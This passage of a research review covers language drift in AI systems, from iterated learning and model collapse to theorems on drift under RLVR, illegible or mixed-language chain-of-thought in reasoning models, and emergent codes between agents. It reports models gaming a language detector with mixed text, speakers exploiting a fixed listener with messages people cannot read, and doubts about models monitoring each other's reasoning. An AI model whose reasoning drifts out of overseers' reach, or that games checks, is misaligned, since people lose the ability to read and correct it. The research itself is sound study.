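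SIL may also work partly because it makes the sender change more slowly. In 80,000 steps of task training, 20 successive teachers train for 4,000 steps each, but the student sender receives only 4,000 imitation updates in total. Elastic Reset, which also returns the sender to earlier weights, preserves English without any imitation. Moving the student's weights slightly towards each teacher's, instead of training the student on the teacher's messages, would show how much of the benefit comes from imitation.

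### Iterated learning with large language models

Researchers have since used iterated learning to study what happens when large language models learn from their own output. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues extend the older theory with an interaction phase, which rules out hypotheses that fail at a task. They prove that a long chain of ideal Bayesian learners settles on a hypothesis that the prior favours among those that remain.

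In the cup-and-key game, English and the exchanged code both succeed, so both would remain. But if the learners start with a slight preference for English, the theory predicts that the chain can amplify it until the exchanged code disappears. Iterated learning would then favour English over an equally successful code, much as a KL penalty does. The same process also eliminates good alternatives. If "cup" and "mug" work equally well and the learners slightly prefer "cup", "mug" disappears. Ren and colleagues suggest stopping early or adding examples of the less common alternatives.

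The theory assumes that all generations share one prior. In SIL, each student instead starts from the previous student, so it can inherit bad habits. The amplification can also favour a private convention, such as the inverted proposals of Liao and colleagues' GPT-3.5 negotiators.

Imitation can change a language even without a task reward or a partner. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Only text passed from one generation to the next, whereas in SIL the student also keeps its weights.

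With LLaMA-2, rare grammatical constructions disappeared first. Guo and colleagues tracked 50 constructions, and the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, measured as entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, vanished after about four generations on average, compared with almost nine for basic sentence patterns. Irregular verbs became regular. "Wrung" turned into "wringed" by the third generation, though the much more common "went" mostly survived all ten.

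The text became more regular but no less grammatical, so a fluency test might not detect the change. These results make it more plausible that SIL narrows the sender's English, as its RealNLL suggests. But the way Guo and colleagues generated text also reduced variety, because it favoured likely words and excluded the least likely ones.

The researchers also measured how systematically sentence structure reflected meaning. Without filtering, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made almost no difference. When another language model kept the 70% that best supported question answering, consistent reasoning and summarising, the score was still 0.48 after ten generations.

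Guo and colleagues take the early rise as evidence that the bottleneck creates structure. They repeated the experiment with artificial, perfectly regular passages to rule out that the bottleneck had only cleaned up noisy text. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak evidence for their argument. The benefit of the task-based filter is much clearer, and suggests that repeated imitation needs some test of whether the text still communicates.

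That test can come from a model that doesn't learn alongside the one being trained. The judge in this experiment didn't learn from the passages, so it couldn't adapt to a private code, and a judge from a different model family gave similar results. But both judges were language models, and Guo and colleagues leave tests with human judges to future work. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that language passed repeatedly through language models gradually comes to suit the models' preferences rather than people's. Filtering with another language model could leave part of that change in place.

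## Language models rewarded only for correct answers

In the self-play experiments, one network wrote a message and another acted on it. A reasoning model trained with RLVR does both. It writes out its reasoning and reads it back before answering, and only the answer is rewarded.

The two settings still differ in ways that could affect drift. The writer and the reader share weights, so every update changes both. A trainer can't freeze only the reader, as Lewis and colleagues froze one of their negotiators. The reader also sees the question, so it may be able to find the answer without the written reasoning. In that case the text could decay because the model doesn't need it.

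In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller proved three theorems about how far a model can drift when it is rewarded only for correct answers. They then trained small models to see when drift happens.

### Drift as distance from human language

Let *x* be a prompt, *z* the reasoning and *y* the answer. If P is the distribution of human language and π is the model, drift is

LD(π) = E[KL(P(*z*, *y* | *x*) || π(*z*, *y* | *x*))],

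where E averages over the prompts people write. Drift is infinite when the model gives no probability to something people might write. The formula covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model can drift by changing its answers alone.

### What the theorems prove

Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model can move arbitrarily far from human language without its reward falling below the starting level. The proof uses a series of models, numbered *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Model *n* behaves like the starting model with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Otherwise, it produces the reasoning that people are least likely to write for the prompt, followed by the right answer. Every model's reward is at least as high as the starting model's, but as *n* grows, the probability of almost everything people would write falls towards zero. At *n* = 99, that probability is a hundredth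 of its starting value, which adds about 4.6 nats of drift, and the total drift has no upper limit.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates written reasoning and answers, does limit drift. Sullivan and Koller assume that the model's cross-entropy on the training distribution never rises, so its KL divergence from that distribution can't end up higher than it started. The training distribution is itself a fixed distance from human language, so the model's drift from human language has a finite bound.

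The bound may be too loose to matter in practice. It depends on the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the training distribution. For long texts, that ratio could be extremely large. The theorem rules out infinite drift under SFT, but it doesn't guarantee readable text.

The third theorem is that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the right answer. People sometimes give wrong ones, so this perfect model assigns zero probability to some of what people write, which makes its drift infinite. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model within some limit produces a model that earns more reward. No model within the limit can earn more than the best one there, so the mixture must exceed the limit. Sullivan and Koller conclude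 that trainers can't limit drift without also limiting reward.

### How much drift a right answer requires

That last proof does not depend on how the reasoning is worded. By this definition, a model that reasons in ordinary English and never gives a wrong answer has infinite drift, just because people make mistakes.

*Almost* perfect accuracy can require very little drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly with probability *c* and the model does so with probability *a*. The drift is then at least

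*c* ln(*c*/*a*) + (1 − *c*) ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *a*)).

A model reaches this minimum by writing what people write, with the successful attempts made more frequent and the failed ones rarer.

| People's accuracy | Least drift for a model that is right 99% of the time | Least drift at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 50% | 1.61 | 2.76 |
| 10% | 3.82 | 5.89 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 6.78 |

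For comparison, swapping the 98% and 2% probabilities of "child" and "punk" in the translation example produces a drift of about 3.7 nats. On questions that people usually get right, a model can reach 99.9% accuracy with a tenth of that drift. Further gains always require more drift, as the theorem states, but cutting the error rate to a tenth of its value never requires more than another 2.3 nats.

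Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but they maintain that it still counts as drift. Their example is a task where human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. They argue that if a model began to answer correctly while still writing the same incorrect reasoning as people, the reasoning would no longer have its original meaning.

This reply holds for tasks that people nearly always fail. As the bottom row of the table shows, a successful model has to write something very different from what people typically write on these tasks, but it can do so with *correct* reasoning in plain English. A new proof for a hard math problem is very unlikely given what people usually write about the problem, and mathematicians can still read it. A model that kept the incorrect reasoning might also ignore it, which wouldn't change what the words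 mean. So the theorem shows that a model can't outperform people while producing the same reasoning and answers as often as they do, not that readable reasoning lowers reward.

### When drift actually happens

The theorem about RLVR describes what training permits, and Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR doesn't cause drift by itself. They add that a particular SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. The models in their proof are hand-made, and ordinary training doesn't select for the strangest text that could precede a right answer. Work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that ordinary RLVR training tends to keep a model near its starting point.

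Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that drift comes from learning new behaviour. If a model already solves a task some of the time before RLVR, training can make its successful reasoning more frequent without changing its language. Researchers call this sharpening. If the model can't yet solve the task, it has to learn new behaviour, which may include new ways of writing.

### A test on school mathematics

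To test the hypothesis, they used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with written solutions. They took three base models, which had learned only to continue text, and trained each with SFT and with DAPO, the RLVR method that has no KL penalty. They ran each combination five times with different random seeds, for 30 runs.

The researchers measured legibility instead of the KL divergence. They adapted a test from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed the fragments to three other small language models without the question. These models had to predict the first model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

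After answering a question, the untrained models went on to invent and answer more questions, and the scoring counted only the last answer. Counting the first answer too gives a rough idea of how often a model could already solve the problem, which helps to separate sharpening from new behaviour. In the legibility rows below, a negative number means that readers found the RLVR reasoning harder to follow than the SFT reasoning.

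| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training, last answer only | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Correct before training, first answer counted too | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside models, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same at matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
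| Legibility to other runs of the same kind, RLVR minus SFT | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| The same at matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after the first answer, and its reasoning stayed as legible as under SFT. Llama and Gemma could barely solve the problems beforehand, and their RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. The novelty hypothesis predicts this pattern. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it succeeded so rarely that the reward gave it little to learn from.

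The drift was mild. In one problem, grooming a dog costs $100 before a 30% discount. After RLVR, Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" but still got the right discounted price for the grooming. In another problem, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more than Lily. Gemma gave Lily's total as 50 + 50 = 100, then added 20 to get 120, the correct number for both together. The arithmetic works only if "Lily's total" means something other than the number of friends Lily has.

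The models did rely on this text. After RLVR, replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another question lowered the probability of its original answer by roughly 0.9 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.4 for Gemma.

The evidence that RLVR caused the drift is weaker. The legibility scores compare RLVR with SFT, not with the untrained models. SFT trained the models to imitate clear human solutions, so it may have *raised* their legibility while RLVR left it where it was. Scoring the untrained models' reasoning up to their first answer would help settle this. The test also measures more than language, because the readers don't see the question. Reasoning in perfect English will confuse them if it leaves out a number they need.

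The support for the novelty hypothesis is a contrast between Qwen and two other models, but Qwen differs from them in size and developer as well as in how much mathematics it could already do. Training one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be a better test. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used only small models and one dataset, that the drift was less severe than in some frontier models, and that they haven't yet tested their third theorem experimentally.

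They also replaced the outside readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR runs understood one another less well than the SFT runs did, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because all the SFT runs had imitated the same solutions. But if the result holds for larger models, developers can't assume that one model can monitor the reasoning of another with the same training.

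### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known large model trained this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

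DeepSeek used a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty didn't keep the model close to its original language.

For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek reports that this reward slightly lowers performance. In its test on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency declined without the reward, while adding it left mathematics scores steady and slightly lowered programming scores.

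Sullivan and Koller see this drop in performance as consistent with their third theorem. The drop is weak evidence for the theorem, which doesn't predict how large it should be, and the mathematics scores didn't fall. They also doubt that language mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people mix languages too.

Like DeepSeek's report, *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) links RLVR to language mixing. The study tested models from successive stages of training on Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages on 14.8% of the problems after pretraining and 8.8% after SFT and training on human preferences. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family that had gone through RLVR, mixed them on 77.4%. With English prompts, all three models almost never mixed languages.

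DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, although R1 was trained with the reward against mixing. Li and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from DeepSeek's account because they always took the model's most likely next token.

Mixing languages sometimes helped. When the researchers blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English in response to Chinese prompts, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, but its results on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination improved. The researchers also followed another model through RLVR and found that mixed-language answers earned more reward than single-language ones, so training made them more common.

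The 5.6-point drop probably overstates what a single-language model would lose, because the researchers imposed the restriction on a finished model that had learned to reason with both languages. DeepSeek applied its reward during training, so its model had time to adapt, and the loss was small.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing increases with task difficulty, while final answers mostly stay in the language of the question. One would expect this from training that checks the answer but does not constrain the reasoning.

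A reward for using one language can also fail. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes training a model to pass both an automatic language detector and a stronger model's check of its reasoning. The trained model often wrote low-quality text that mixed many Chinese and English words with enough of the target language to pass the detector. The detector gave only a yes or no for the whole response, which is easier to exploit than DeepSeek's count of words.

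### Illegible reasoning that turned out to be partly a software fault

Jose makes stronger claims about illegible reasoning in the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jose found stretches of apparent nonsense inside otherwise sensible reasoning, including in DeepSeek-R1. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, removing those stretches considerably harmed performance. They infer that the text was useful to the model and therefore legible to it.

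The second step doesn't follow. A model may do worse after the cut because it wasn't trained on reasoning with pieces missing. The extra tokens might also allow further computation, regardless of their content. Replacing the nonsense with other nonsense of the same length would test whether the content matters.

The R1 results have a more basic problem. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) repeated the experiment with Jose's code but had a different company run the model. R1 attempted 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible its reasoning was.

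| Company running DeepSeek-R1 | Average illegibility | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 28.8% |

None of the new reasoning scored above 5, whereas a fifth of Jose's scored 7 or more. On the questions with the most illegible reasoning in the original run, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the repeat. nostalgebraist concludes that the first company probably set the model up incorrectly. If so, the most illegible text came from a malfunction rather than from a language the model learned from the reward.

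Jose largely accepted this and wrote that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He still finds the evidence that models get some use from illegible text interesting, and notes that such text could help a model even if clear reasoning would help more. In another of his tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were barely correlated overall. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and warns about the limits of using language models to judge it.

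OpenAI's models provide better evidence of drift. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that some terms in the reasoning of its o3 model changed meaning during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Sullivan and Koller also reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning containing the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions".

Odd reasoning can also be an imitation of how people write. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* (2026) examines DeepSeek-V3.2, whose reasoning gets more clipped as it goes on and occasionally slips into Chinese. The abbreviations often save no tokens, so they don't look like a new, compressed code, even though DeepSeek penalised long reasoning. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one, and one 92-token passage needs only 89 when written out in full. Some of the Chinese contains misspellings typical of people typing by sound. The post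 concludes that the model had picked up the shorthand of people taking quick notes.

That explanation fits DeepSeek-V3.2 better than o3. In the comments on the post, one reader quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3's reasoning, which doesn't look like notes a person would write. Another commenter says that most of this repetition appeared during later safety training, but that changes in word meaning were already visible before then. If so, the most obvious oddities in o3's text are poor evidence about the effects of rewarding correct answers.

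Readable reasoning in a released model is also poor evidence that RLVR leaves language unchanged, because other steps in training may have kept the reasoning readable. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reviews how several developers train their reasoning models. For instance, DeepSeek filtered R1's training examples for readability, and Qwen3's developers removed incomprehensible text from theirs.

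### Does better reasoning become harder to follow?

Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 open reasoning models by showing parts of their reasoning to two weaker models and checking whether they could then solve the problem. More accurate models tended to help the weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked second to last in how much it helped.

The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which shared third place for accuracy, ranked first and third for helping weaker models. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two overall rankings is only about −0.17. Models also score higher on helping if they show every step, so a low score may reflect concise reasoning rather than strange language. Because the models differ in many ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

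Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and found that their reasoning often became more informative. They planted hints in the questions and had another model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. They scored the reasoning by multiplying the share of influenced answers the judge correctly identified by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified. In the first 300 training steps, the largest gain in this score ranged from 0.06 for training on science problems to 0.17 for training on instruction following. Over the next 500 steps, the further change ranged from −0.04 to +0.09.

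Training Qwen3-4B on science problems made its reasoning less informative on programming questions, and very hard training problems brought almost no gain. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains they did find mainly to sharpening, in which the model's reasoning patterns become narrower and more predictable.

This is compatible with the novelty hypothesis. Both models had already learned to write long reasoning by imitation, so RLVR could build on that, as it did with Sullivan and Koller's Qwen. But Xiong and colleagues didn't measure language drift, and whether reasoning mentions a hint that decided the answer doesn't show how fluent the reasoning is.

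## What drift shows about human word meaning and task-optimal codes

When two agents start using "punk" for children, they change the word but keep the category, since they still treat children as one group. Other agents may change the category itself, for example by using one word for everything that earns the same reward. Researchers call both changes semantic drift, but only a change of category suggests that an agent's concepts have moved away from people's.

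### Relabelling and regrouping

Relabelling gives an old category a new word, while regrouping changes the categories. Suppose a language has two words, "animal" for a cat and a dog, and "dish" for a cup and a bowl. The cat and the cup are black, and the dog and the bowl are white.

| Code | Cat | Dog | Cup | Bowl | Matches with English | Matches after the best relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
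| English | animal | animal | dish | dish | 4 | 4 |
| Relabelled | dish | dish | animal | animal | 0 | 4 |
| Regrouped by colour | animal | dish | animal | dish | 2 | 2 |
| Relabelled and partly regrouped | dish | dish | dish | animal | 1 | 3 |

The last column shows the corrected score, which is the most matches that any one-to-one exchange of the agent's words can give. With two words, the only options are to leave them alone or swap them. Swapping raises the relabelled code from the worst plain score to a perfect corrected one, but it doesn't help the code that groups by colour. The corrected score needs a baseline because it can't fall below 2 in this example, and it averages 2.75 across the 16 possible codes.

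Scores without this correction can mislead. In the strategy game of Jacob and colleagues, an executor that cleanly swapped two unit names would have an off-diagonal mass of 2, even though every category would remain intact. That is about the same as the 1.98 they measured for their multitask executor.

The two changes also affect the reward differently. A relabelling that the receiver undoes never changes the reward, but regrouping can, depending on the task. If the receiver has to put black things in one box and white things in another, the colour code always succeeds, while English succeeds half the time because the receiver has to guess the colour. So a task can reward regrouping, while relabelling can arise by accident if both agents pick it up.

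### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, sets out an argument in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that agents' categories should end up close to people's anyway. He starts from the observation that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away from it. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the gearbox will do.

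Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability means that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away. Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that a wide variety of learners, including artificial ones, learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth adds in slides that the idea provides a neat model for the foundations of language.

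The hypothesis is about concepts and doesn't predict which words express them. French and English speakers use different words for a child, but nobody concludes that their concepts differ. So drift that only changes which words express which concepts doesn't count against the hypothesis.

"Punk" doesn't support it either. The second agent in that game had to reproduce human German, which has a word for children, so the reward preserved the category. The drift of "swordman" towards "spearman" is partly a regrouping, since the two names came to overlap, but it followed the reward. The agents blurred an existing distinction but couldn't invent a new unit, because the game supplied the list of units.

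The private cue behind "Mike has a hat" is harder to classify. It may correspond to no human category, although the researchers guessed that it was a yellow hat or a darker picture, both of which people can name.

A regrouping would count against the hypothesis if it remained after the best relabelling, people couldn't describe it in their own terms, and it appeared in agents with a wide range of tasks. If such agents also disagreed with one another, that would count against convergence. If they agreed with one another but not with people, that would support convergence but count against human-compatibility. Sullivan and Koller's separately trained reasoning models drifted in different ways, but this doesn't yet show that concepts diverge, because the test measured how well one model could follow another's text and didn't correct for relabelling.

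A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that abstractions can be useful without being unique. The success of science shows that short summaries work, but competing scientific schools suggest that more than one set of summaries can work for the same phenomenon. If so, a learner could have good concepts that differ from ours. *Natural Abstractions*, a later critique of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical description of those abstractions. Drift experiments bear only on the claim of similarity.

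### Codes that agents invent from scratch

Agents that start with English inherit its categories, so they can't show which categories agents would develop without it. Agents that invent their own code are a better test of that.

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), an answerer sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, such as dotted or solid. Each property has four possible values, so there are 64 possible objects. A questioner has to report two of the properties, such as colour and shape, after two rounds in which each agent sends one symbol.

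With 64 symbols each, the agents earned nearly perfect rewards on the training objects. But the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. On new objects the agents succeeded only 25.6% of the time, because they had not agreed on symbols for new combinations.

The researchers then allowed only three question symbols, one for each property, and twelve answer symbols, one for each value. The agents still didn't use them that way, and the meaning of an answer depended on the round in which it was given. Symbols took on consistent meanings only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. After that, it always gave the same answer for blue when the question was about colour.

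Relabelling cannot turn a name for a whole object into separate words for "purple" and "square". *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) describes an agent that uses "1" for a solid purple square and "2" for a solid purple circle. Another agent that has learned "1" cannot infer from it that "2" also involves purple.

Still, the concepts behind these codes were ordinary. The answerer received each object as a list of its colour, shape and style, and the questioner had to report those same properties to earn the reward. The agents expressed human categories in an inconvenient way, so a strange code isn't enough to show that the agents' concepts differ from ours.

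*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) looked at the agents' internal representations instead. The sender and receiver saw the same two photographs, always of different kinds of things, and the sender picked one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. For each network, the researchers calculated how similar its internal vectors were for every pair of photographs, then correlated these similarities between networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two networks rank the pairs in the same order of similarity.

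In the 96 of 100 runs that succeeded, the sender's and receiver's representations correlated at 0.98 with each other, but each correlated at only 0.33 with those of the image-recognition network that supplied their input. In the four failed runs, the agents' representations correlated less with each other (0.39) and more with the network's (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). Learning to communicate evidently moved the agents' representations away from the network's, which capture kinds of objects. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

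When the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, the receiver still picked the right pattern 95% of the time. When they made the other pattern the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. A symbol therefore seems to have meant something like "the one with more of some low-level feature" rather than "dog" or "chair".

Showing the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of things should have forced them to use concepts, but only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and a pair trained this way still scored 87% on noise.

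This is much better evidence of meanings without human categories than "Mike has a hat". The agents' success on noise shows only that they didn't need concepts, but the correlations suggest they weren't using them for real photographs either. However, *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that such models usually get their input from a fixed vision network. These models can show how a code relates to that input, but not how communication would change vision.

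The game also gave the agents little reason to find natural abstractions. Wentworth's summaries are valuable because they help predict distant parts of the world, but these agents only had to tell two pictures apart, which they could do using any feature on which the pictures differed, and they never used the information again.

### Colour names close to human ones

Colour naming produces a more human-like result. Researchers judge a set of colour names by its complexity and its accuracy. Complexity is the mutual information between the speaker's meaning *M* and the word *W*. If the speaker always uses the same word for the same meaning, this equals the entropy of the words. Two equally common words then have a complexity of 1 bit, and four have a complexity of 2 bits. Accuracy is the mutual information between the word and the thing in the world, *U*.

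An efficient system minimises

I(M; W) − β I(U; W),

where β ≥ 1 sets how much accuracy counts. No other system of the same complexity is more accurate. In the earlier example, English and the colour code both cost 1 bit, but English is more accurate if a cat resembles a dog more than it resembles a cup. Relabelling changes neither quantity.

Human colour names lie close to the theoretical limit. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether names developed by neural networks would also be close to it. A speaker named one of 330 colours with a single word, and a listener chose between that colour and another. The speaker had 1,024 words, enough to name every colour separately, but the codes from the 60 successful games were about as simple as human ones and about as close to the limit.

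Success in the game doesn't explain this simplicity. Codes built with a clustering method succeeded every time but needed 3.1 to 5.4 bits. The most successful networks used 2.2 to 2.7 bits and succeeded 95% to 99% of the time.

This seems to be because each message was a single, discrete symbol. When the researchers let messages blend several symbols during training, the codes became more complex and eventually less efficient. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour names don't depend on specifically human biology. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues also found a nearly optimal trade-off in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020), using a game where the listener has to reconstruct the colour from the word alone.

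An efficient code can have categories very unlike human ones. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated colour systems by placing category centres at random. They compared these with the World Color Survey, which covers 110 unwritten languages, using a score of how much the categories differ, regardless of the words. About 38% of the random systems were clearly unlike every human system, and these were more efficient on average than the human ones.

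The researchers then added new learners in each generation. A speaker that started with random weights learned from 300 examples that the previous speaker had produced. A new listener learned to understand this speaker, and the two then trained together on a colour game. When this process began with the efficient systems that were unlike human ones, their average dissimilarity to the closest human system fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and they became slightly more efficient.

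Learning without the game made the codes too simple, and about 6% ended with a single word for all colours. Playing the game without new learners made the codes more complex than human systems. Chaabouni and colleagues got human levels of complexity from a game alone, but their listener had an easier job because it only had to choose between two colours.

These results support human-compatibility to some extent, because the networks had no human colour names to imitate. But both studies gave them information about human perception by representing colours in CIELAB, a colour space that approximates how people see. The reward in Carlsson and colleagues' game also depended on distances in that space. The experiments therefore show that human-like perception, communication and repeated learning together can produce human-like categories, but not that a learner with very different senses would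 find the same ones.

### What holds human meanings in place

A single task can favour categories that are useless for anything else. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who has two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If the only goal is to drive straight, the best words mean "straight" and "veering". Words that divide the circle in half would convey the angle most accurately, and would also help with turning left or right.

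If every angle is equally likely and "straight" covers 10 of the 360 degrees, the words "straight" and "veering" convey 0.18 bits about the angle on average, compared with 1 bit for two words that each cover half the circle.

Tucker and colleagues trained colour-naming agents with and without extra terms that rewarded informative messages and penalised complex ones. Agents trained only on success in the game scored 0.38 or 0.42 on dissimilarity to human colour-naming systems, depending on the type of network, while the best agents with the extra terms scored 0.15. The networks also differed in design, but the researchers report similar results with the terms added to another type.

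In a second experiment, with photographs, a stronger reward for informativeness helped the agents communicate about kinds of objects they had never seen in training. As the messages became more informative, their similarity to English, by one measure, rose until they were about as informative as English names for the same pictures, and then fell.

People don't need a separate term for informativeness if they use the same words for many tasks. In the example of the cat, dog, cup and bowl, we can add three tasks to sorting by colour: deciding what to feed, what to put in the dishwasher and what might run away. The receiver knows the task but hears only one word. If the four tasks are equally common, English succeeds 87.5% of the time and the colour code 62.5%. English does better because being an animal predicts many other properties, whereas being black, in this example, predicts none. This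 is close to Wentworth's idea of a summary that remains useful far from the thing it describes.

However, English with its two words swapped also succeeds 87.5% of the time. Having many tasks preserves the categories but doesn't determine which word names which category. In Jacob and colleagues' two-button game, conflicting tasks preserved the English labels only because the executor was already biased towards them.

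People keep the usual meanings of words because they need many other speakers to understand them. Someone who agreed with one friend to swap the words "animal" and "dish" would have to switch back when talking to everyone else, whereas two agents that talk only to each other never have to.

New learners can protect categories or labels, depending on how they start. The learners in Carlsson and colleagues' simulation started from random weights, so they favoured categories that were easy to learn but didn't favour any particular word. In Lu and colleagues' seeded iterated learning, each student starts from a model already trained on English, so the English labels have an advantage too. Human children are somewhere in between, because they start without words but learn from many people who mostly agree on what words mean.

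### Shorthand between people

Even so, people constantly make up private meanings. In 1996, the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark used the term "conceptual pact" for an agreement between two speakers about how to think of and refer to something. Bouchacourt and Baroni compare their agents' shared representations to such a pact.

Vaduguru and colleagues give the everyday example of someone who directs a visitor to "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building", and on the next visit just says "the patio". They also cite a large study in which people repeatedly described abstract shapes to each other. Meanings became more stable within each pair while they diverged between pairs. Human pairs resemble pairs of agents in this respect, so divergence by itself isn't a sign of alien concepts.

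The two people build their private meaning on an ordinary one and use it only with each other. "The patio" still refers to a patio, and they fill in the missing details from their conversation. The visitor can ask which patio, and both people go back to the longer description with somebody new. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, by contrast, had no ordinary meaning to build on or return to.

Language models don't readily form this kind of shorthand without training for it. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, found that none of the off-the-shelf models they tested became more efficient over a game with recurring items. The models often wrote longer messages as the game went on and kept changing their words for the same item. Extra training improved this, but people still shortened their messages more than any model did.

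Vaduguru and colleagues' trained speaker learned to form such shorthand, both for photographs and for tangrams, which are abstract figures with no standard names. Over a game, its messages about tangrams became 29% shorter while people's success rose by 27%. In the last round, people responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only for success. It shortened its messages mostly by dropping grammatical words such as articles and prepositions, as people do, although it had seen no examples of people forming conventions.

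Speakers rewarded only for brevity did little better than chance with another language model as the listener. The researchers also mention the risk that a model recommending a product could keep its message short by leaving out something the buyer needs to know.

Sullivan and Koller argue that this method can't cause arbitrary drift because its goal is efficient communication with people. That seems too strong, because the listener during training was a model, and other speaker models have learned to exploit a fixed listener with messages that people don't understand. The tests with people show that this didn't happen here, but the training objective doesn't rule it out.

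### Text that models can read and people can't

People can also find a text unreadable when its concepts are entirely familiar. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents without keeping them readable for people. With only a prompt and no training, the models produced what the paper calls BabelTele, a mix of abbreviations, emoji, arrows, mathematical symbols and words from several languages.

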